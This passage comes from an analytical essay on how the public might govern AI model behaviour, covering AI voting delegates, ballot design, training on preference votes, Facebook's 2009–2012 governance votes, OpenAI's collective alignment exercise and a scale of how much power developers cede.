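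Majumdar and colleagues also exclude people who abstain on purpose, because those people may not want an agent to vote for them. The developer would therefore need each user's permission, and a user who ignores a three-question poll may ignore that request too. The developer could build agents from people's conversations with the assistant, but a patient who asked about her medicines didn't agree to have those questions used to vote for her.

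People could keep control by treating the agent's vote as a default. A week before voting closes, the agent could show its user how it plans to vote and why. If she disagreed, she could cast her own ballot, which would replace the agent's. LiquidFeedback already lets people override their human delegates by voting themselves.

The agent's explanation might not help her much. In Yang and colleagues' experiment, the models' explanations of their individual votes were convincing, yet changing the order of the projects changed the collective result. A better check would be to show her how the agent votes with the options in two different orders, and ask her to decide whenever the votes differ.

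Replacing people's judgement with a machine's also loses what they gain from discussion, as Enríquez, Pei and Pentland (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper for the ICML machine learning conference. A patient might change her mind after hearing a pharmacist describe a poisoning, while her agent would keep voting on her opinions from last year. Enríquez and colleagues would use AI to summarise arguments and translate between participants, and leave the decision to people. Their objection is stronger when the agent replaces someone who would have joined the discussion than when it replaces someone who would have stayed away.

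### From proposals to deployed agents

People have promoted several AI politicians, including SAM in New Zealand and Leader Lars in Denmark. Gudiño and colleagues report that these politicians attracted more attention than votes. In Tama City, near Tokyo, the "AI Mayor" received 4,013 votes in 2018 and 516 in 2022. Each campaign offered everyone the same representative, so the results are weak evidence about whether people would accept a personal agent.

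DAOs are a more natural place to try AI delegates, because software can vote through the same kind of account as a person. In *Toward Web 4.0*, a survey of AI agents on blockchains, Xia, Li and colleagues (2026) report that these agents have begun to take part in governance, but they found only isolated studies of this. Only two of 13 proposed Ethereum standards that deal directly with AI or agents were final, although projects sometimes use drafts.

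Xia and colleagues also cite an estimate that blockchain-based AI agents had a market value of $8.6 billion in December 2024. That figure measures what investors would pay for the projects, not how many votes their agents have cast. Some agents act alone, while others only assist a person. An agent that summarises proposals for a human delegate isn't an AI delegate, even if its makers advertise it as one.

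Evidence of real use would have to include the votes an agent had cast, the voting weight people had delegated to it and how often they had overruled it. A public blockchain can supply the first two, but it records only which account voted, not whether a person or a model made the choice.

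## Who votes, on what, and whether the developer is bound

Whether people, delegates or AI agents vote, a counting rule leaves the developer to decide who may take part, what options are on the ballot, how the result affects the model, and whether the developer may reject the result. If the developer announces that 60% of votes were for more caution in medical advice, voters and the engineers who train the next model could understand that statement very differently.

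### Sixty per cent of whom

The 60% is a share of votes, and the number of people who cast those votes depends on the voting rule. Under quadratic voting, 30% of the voters could produce it by casting 7 votes each while the rest cast 2 each. Under liquid democracy, a few hundred delegates might have cast most of the votes. If 80,000 of the million users voted directly, the 60% would be 48,000 people, or less than 5% of users.

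A vote among users also leaves out other people the rule affects. A father who asks the assistant how much medicine to give his daughter is a user, but his daughter isn't. In *AI of the People, by the People, for the People*, Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues (2026) count everyone affected by an AI system as a stakeholder, which often means the general public.

Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, suggest that a company has the strongest moral reason to hand over a decision when the decision imposes costs or benefits on third parties, the people affected cannot easily opt out, and the stakes justify the effort of a democratic process. The medical rule meets these conditions much better than the question about bluntness, which mostly concerns the person reading the answer. The developer could let each user set the level of bluntness instead of holding a vote.

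It would be difficult to open the medical vote to everyone affected, because nobody has a list of those people and identity checks would have to cover people without accounts. But a vote among users only would favour the places where the assistant is popular. Location matters here because being told to "see a doctor" is only a small inconvenience for someone with a clinic nearby but is useless to someone who can't reach one.

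### More caution than what

"More caution" could cover several different rules. Suppose the developer had asked people to choose among four:

| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Keep the current rule | 40% |
| Send people to a doctor | 25% |
| Ask about other medicines, then answer | 20% |
| Answer with a stronger warning | 15% |

Sixty per cent want more caution, but the current rule has more support than any other single option. If the ballot had offered only the current rule and sending people to a doctor, everyone who wanted a question or a warning might have chosen the current rule, which would then have won by 75% to 25%. The same opinions can therefore produce a majority for more caution or a larger majority against it, depending on who writes the options.

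Fish, Gölz and colleagues (2023), in *Generative Social Choice*, make a similar point about the 2016 Brexit referendum, in which voters couldn't choose anything between the status quo and a clean break. They propose using a language model to draft the options from what participants write. The model writes new statements that a group of people might share and predicts how strongly each person would agree with a given statement.

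In a trial on abortion policy, the process reduced the written opinions of 100 US residents to five statements, each representing 20 people. A second sample of 100 then judged the statements, and 84% said that their assigned statement captured their view "excellently" or "exceptionally".

The process also has a mathematical guarantee: if all members of a group of 20 would rate the same possible statement at least 6, at least one of them will be assigned a statement they rate 6 or higher. But the guarantee covers only one member of the group, and it assumes that the model predicts everyone's ratings perfectly. Five statements also don't settle which rule the assistant should follow, so they would be more useful as a draft of the ballot.

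Another approach is to ask people for the values behind their preferences. *What are human values* (2024) describes a trial in which a representative sample of 500 Americans considered what should guide a model's answers to three divisive requests, including one for advice about abortion. Participants judged which values were wiser, and values from people with relevant experience, such as women who had sought abortion advice, often ranked highest without anyone having to define the experts beforehand. About 89% of participants felt well represented, though that figure measures satisfaction with the process, not how a model behaved afterwards.

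### From a percentage to a trained model

Somebody then has to write an instruction. OpenAI keeps its instructions in the Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave. According to *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), some of the spec's rules are hard limits, while others are defaults that users or developers can change. If "more caution" became a default, a company that built a health app on the model might be able to switch it off. If it became a hard limit, even a patient who understood the risks couldn't switch it off. The 60% vote doesn't show whether voters wanted a default or a hard limit.

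A model's behavior may also differ from the written rule. OpenAI gives several reasons why its models don't fully follow the Model Spec. Training can lag behind changes to the text or teach something that conflicts with it, and no training can cover every situation. A model can also learn to give the right answers for the wrong reasons. For example, a model that has learned to be cautious whenever a drug is named might refuse a student's chemistry question but answer a dangerous question that names no drug.

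The developer could skip the written rule and train on people's choices directly. Suppose people compare pairs of answers, one cautious and one direct, and prefer the cautious one 60% of the time. A common training method gives the cautious answer a score that is log(60/40) higher. It then trains the model to give high-scoring answers while penalising it for moving away from its original behaviour. If the model originally gave each kind of answer half the time, its odds of giving the cautious one after ideal training are

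(60/40)^(1/β)

where β is the strength of the penalty. With β at 1, the model gives the cautious answer 60% of the time. With β at 0.5, it does so 69% of the time, and with β at 0.1, 98% of the time. An engineer's choice of β therefore decides whether the minority keeps some influence or almost none, and few voters will ever hear of it.

### Facebook's user votes

Between 2009 and 2012, Facebook held three votes on its policies, each open to hundreds of millions of people. In February 2009, after users protested against its new terms of service, Facebook (2009) promised that everyone who was an active user the day before the announcement could vote on replacement terms. The result would bind the company if more than 30% of active users voted. Later policy changes could also go to a vote, but Facebook excluded decisions about its products.

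Just before Facebook's first governance vote closed, turnout was 0.32% of about 200 million users, and three-quarters of those voting favoured the new documents, according to the Los Angeles Times in *Facebook governance vote is a homework assignment no one did* (2009). Facebook's lawyer said the company would adopt the documents anyway and consider lowering the turnout threshold, ABC News reported in *Facebook To Adopt New Governing Documents*.

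The threshold was still 30% in June 2012, when most voters rejected Facebook's proposed changes. In a statement that the Benton Institute reposted as *Results of the Facebook Site Governance Vote*, Facebook called the result advisory and said the changes would go ahead. That November, Facebook proposed ending the votes, along with other policy changes, and put the proposals to a final vote. DW's *Facebook in the firing line* (2012) reported 589,141 votes against the changes and 79,731 in favour.

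| | April 2009 | June 2012 | December 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Users | about 200 million | over 900 million | about 1 billion |
| Votes needed to bind Facebook | 60 million | over 270 million | 300 million |
| Votes cast | over 600,000 | 342,632 | 668,872 |
| Share supporting Facebook's proposal | about 75% | about 13% | about 12% |
| Facebook's decision | adopted it | adopted it | adopted it |

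Facebook followed its own rules and did what it had proposed each time. Some users blamed the low turnout on polls that were hard to find, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Facebook vote results*. Elliot Schrage, a Facebook vice president, replied that the company had told people about the vote by email and in their news feeds. Better publicity would probably have raised turnout, but even a hundred times as many votes in December 2012 would have brought it to only about 7%.

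A turnout threshold also gives some people a reason not to vote. Suppose 20% of users oppose a change and 15% support it. If they all vote, turnout is 35% and the change fails. If the supporters abstain, turnout is 20%, which is below the threshold, so the result is advisory and the company can go ahead. Requiring a minimum number of votes for the winning side instead would remove this incentive.

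Facebook also had a crude measure of preference intensity. It had said it would hold a vote on a change if enough users commented on it. Consumer Watchdog put the trigger at 7,000 comments and reported that privacy activists reached it by copying and pasting. For the vote to count, 300 million users then had to take part. Schrage (2012), in *Proposed Updates to our Governing Documents*, argued that the trigger rewarded the quantity of comments over their quality. He was probably right, since pasting a comment takes almost no effort. But although he had criticised the trigger, he proposed to abolish the vote and keep the comments.

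Delegation could have raised the count only if users who didn't vote had chosen delegates. To reach 300 million in December 2012, voters would have had to cast an average of about 449 votes each. The record of DAOs gives little reason to expect that much delegation, since their turnout is low even though they allow it. Quadratic voting would not have raised turnout, because people who don't vote don't spend credits.

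### What AI developers ask the public

AI companies have mostly invited selected groups to comment on their models. In Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*, a roughly representative group of Americans proposed principles for a chatbot and voted on one another's. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic removed duplicates, adjusted the wording slightly and trained a research model on the result. Anthropic later used one of the clauses to train a model it released, a small but traceable change.

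Meta's Community Forums put open-ended questions about AI to groups meant to be representative. The groups' conclusions inform Meta's policies and products, but Meta doesn't have to follow them.

*Sharing the latest Model Spec* mentions pilot studies that OpenAI ran with around 1,000 people. In August 2025, OpenAI published a further exercise, which it calls collective alignment. For this exercise, it recruited about 1,000 people living in 19 countries, roughly a third of them in the United States. All had to be able to read English. Each participant saw 5 to 20 prompts, ranked four possible answers to each, and explained their choices.

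A model then ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and people agreed with it about 80% of the time. They disagreed mainly over political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. The 80% figure may overstate how well the Model Spec itself matches people's views, because OpenAI had already trained the ranking model on human preference data, which probably influenced how it applied the rules.

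OpenAI used two methods to find possible changes to the text. In the first, a reasoning model searched the disagreements for patterns, drafted changes and tested whether they brought the rankings closer to the participants'. In the second, a researcher read the responses and drafted changes, and a model checked whether participants' explanations supported them. The researcher noticed that participants would want the assistant to respond to indirect signs of suicidal intent, which the automated method missed.

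OpenAI then reviewed the proposals internally. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest for reasons of principle or feasibility. It didn't ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant. It also says it is less likely to adopt changes to rules with higher authority, so the public had the least influence over the rules that users can't override.

OpenAI's review of participants' objections was defensible because participants judged one answer at a time, and someone who liked a persuasive political message may not have considered what would happen if campaigns produced millions of them. But OpenAI also wrote the Model Spec, chose the prompts and decided which objections to accept. If participants had asked for more caution in medical advice, OpenAI's procedure would have allowed it to accept, reword or postpone the request.

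*CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026) reports further data from the same participants, showing how much they cared. For each prompt, people rated six criteria for a good answer from −10 ("avoid this") to 10 ("do this") and could add their own. As on a Likert scale, they had no fixed budget of points to divide among the criteria. The cleaned data contain about 15,000 criteria for 986 prompts.

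To score an answer, Hitzig and colleagues multiply each criterion's average rating by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. Suppose 16 people rate "tell the user to see a doctor" at an average of 5, and one person writes "ask about other medicines" and rates it 10. Both criteria count for 10, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. Adding up the ratings instead would give the first criterion 80 and the second 10. The formula is reasonable because participants had no chance to rate criteria that others wrote, but it is another rule about voting power that they didn't choose.

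A shorter version of the data keeps up to four highly rated criteria per prompt and drops those that conflict with them. Hitzig and colleagues acknowledge that this version often reflects the dominant views among the participants. It could entirely leave out the views of a few patients who cared intensely about getting direct answers.

They then tested the scores on 982 people, 297 of whom hadn't taken part before. When two answers had different scores, individual participants preferred the higher-scoring one a little over 60% of the time. The scores matched the crowd's combined ranking about 75% of the time, so they describe the group better than they describe its individual members. Hitzig and colleagues offer the data as a way to measure the gap between what models do and what people want, and don't treat high scores as a target models must reach.

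### A random sample or an open vote

One Facebook user objected that 650,000 votes were far more than needed to find out what a billion people thought, since pollsters use about 3,000. He was right about random samples: one of 3,000 has a margin of error of about two percentage points. But the voters had chosen to take part, and people who were angry about the changes probably had more reason to vote. More votes from the same kind of person would not have corrected this.

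Alternatively, an AI developer could choose 150 users at random as voters, pay them for several days, and let them question pharmacists and patients before deciding. Enríquez and colleagues cite studies in which people who deliberated in this way learned more about the issue, took more moderate positions and became more willing to accept decisions they disliked. Medical advice involves both facts and values, so time to learn the facts could matter more than any improvement to the voting method.

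Citizens' assemblies are small, usually with 50 to 200 members, and deliberative polls, which survey people before and after a discussion, rarely have more than a few hundred. Enríquez and colleagues describe the choice as "meaningful deliberation for the few, or superficial participation for the many". If 1% of users have a particular illness, a random group of 150 has a 22% chance of including none of them. The organisers can reserve places for patients, but then they must decide which groups deserve a place. People with jobs and children may also be more likely to refuse the invitation.

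Enríquez and colleagues want to use AI to bring more people into these discussions. A model could ask people to reconsider a first reaction, group thousands of comments by theme, and warn someone that a message is likely to offend. Adding a person would require computing time instead of a trained facilitator's time. They prefer this to liquid democracy because they think the real problem is how people form their opinions, whereas liquid democracy changes who represents whom. However, they admit that language models tend to under-represent minority views in summaries. A summary that left out the six thousand patients would harm them as much as an ordinary majority vote would.

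Supporters of open voting can reply that an assembly of 150 leaves 999,850 users with no vote. Nobody chose the members, and nobody can remove them. Under liquid democracy, a user who doesn't want to study the question can still pick her own representative and take her vote back. Fish and colleagues add that voting, unlike deliberation, can include very large numbers of people and lets mathematicians prove things about its results. An assembly also depends on whoever selects the experts and writes the briefing, and a developer with a stake in the outcome might find 150 people easier to steer than 80,000.

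The case for open voting is weaker in practice. The Hoover Institution's *Liquid Democracy* (2025), a video with Andrew Hall, lists low participation, concentrated votes and weak incentives to take part among the problems in real uses of delegation, though it also presents these uses as promising. When only 0.07% of users vote, as at Facebook, open access mostly benefits people who are already organised. An assembly at least gives shift workers and campaigners the same chance of being invited.

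The developer could combine random selection with an open vote. A randomly chosen group could study the evidence and write the options, and all users could then vote on them or delegate their votes. This would take the agenda away from the developer while still giving every user a vote. The developer could also put the same options to a second random sample. If the two results differed sharply, turnout had probably distorted the open vote. The developer would need to say beforehand which result counted, because otherwise it could pick the one it preferred.

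### Consultation and binding power

Ovadya and colleagues, two of whom work at Meta, grade such schemes by how much power the company gives up. Their Democracy Levels run from L0 to L5. Applied to medical advice, they look like this:

| Level | What the developer does |
|---|---|
| L0 | Writes the rule alone |
| L1 | Asks the public, then decides what to do with the answer |
| L2 | Adopts the rule the public writes, unless it vetoes or amends it under a procedure set in advance |
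| L3 | Adopts the rule and has no veto, unless the rule turns out to be infeasible |
| L4 | Also commits to holding a binding vote whenever a set event occurs, such as a new model |
| L5 | Also gives up control over when and how such votes take place |

A vote result such as "60% for more caution" can't rank above L1, because from L2 upwards the public has to produce a rule that the developer can apply as written. A vague question therefore leaves power with the company, even if the company sincerely promises to follow the answer.

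Ovadya and colleagues put both *Collective Constitutional AI* and the Community Forums at L1. Anthropic's exercise could have reached L2 if the company had set out in advance how it would edit the principles and on what grounds it could reject them. OpenAI's collective alignment also fits L1, since the company reviewed every proposal and could turn any of them down. Meta's Oversight Board, which sits outside the company's management, reaches L4 for its decisions on individual posts. But the board wasn't designed to represent the public, and its advice on general policy is only L1. Whether a process binds the company is therefore a separate question from whether the people taking part represent the public.

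Facebook's scheme came close to L4 on paper, because enough comments would trigger a vote that could bind the company. But none of the three votes met the turnout threshold, so all of them were only advisory. Facebook also controlled the scheme's rules, which allowed it to end the scheme even though 88% of voters objected.

Ovadya and colleagues warn that a company that commits to a badly designed process may have to carry out a bad decision. An open quadratic vote with weak checks on fake accounts would be poorly suited to L3, particularly on a question where a wrong answer could poison someone. L2 seems more suitable for a first vote on medical advice, with a short list of grounds for a veto and an outside body to judge whether the developer has kept to it. The developer could also limit how long it is bound. Ovadya and colleagues mention a decision that binds for two years, or until a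 model passes a certain test.

The levels measure power over one kind of decision, while Bachmann and colleagues ask how many decisions the public gets to make. They follow an AI system from the first proposal to its use and find questions for the public at every stage. For medicine, these questions would include whether the assistant should answer medical questions at all, which data it learns from, who labels an answer as cautious, and how training weighs caution against helpfulness. If the public had a binding vote only on the wording of a rule, the developer would still decide all of these, and could follow the rule as worded and still produce an assistant that the voters didn't want. That would confirm the doubts of participants in the Inclusive.AI studies who didn't trust developers to carry out the results.

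Nobody could hold a million-person vote on each of these questions. Bachmann and colleagues accept that most people lack the expertise for some of them, and suggest that advocacy groups or regulators could represent the public there. They also think different groups may deserve different weight at different stages, so patients might count for more on the medical rule than on the choice of training data. They propose that a democratic body, such as a council that deliberates with expert advice, set those weights so that the developer can't set them to suit itself. If the developer still decided how to choose the council, it would keep a good deal of influence over every later vote.
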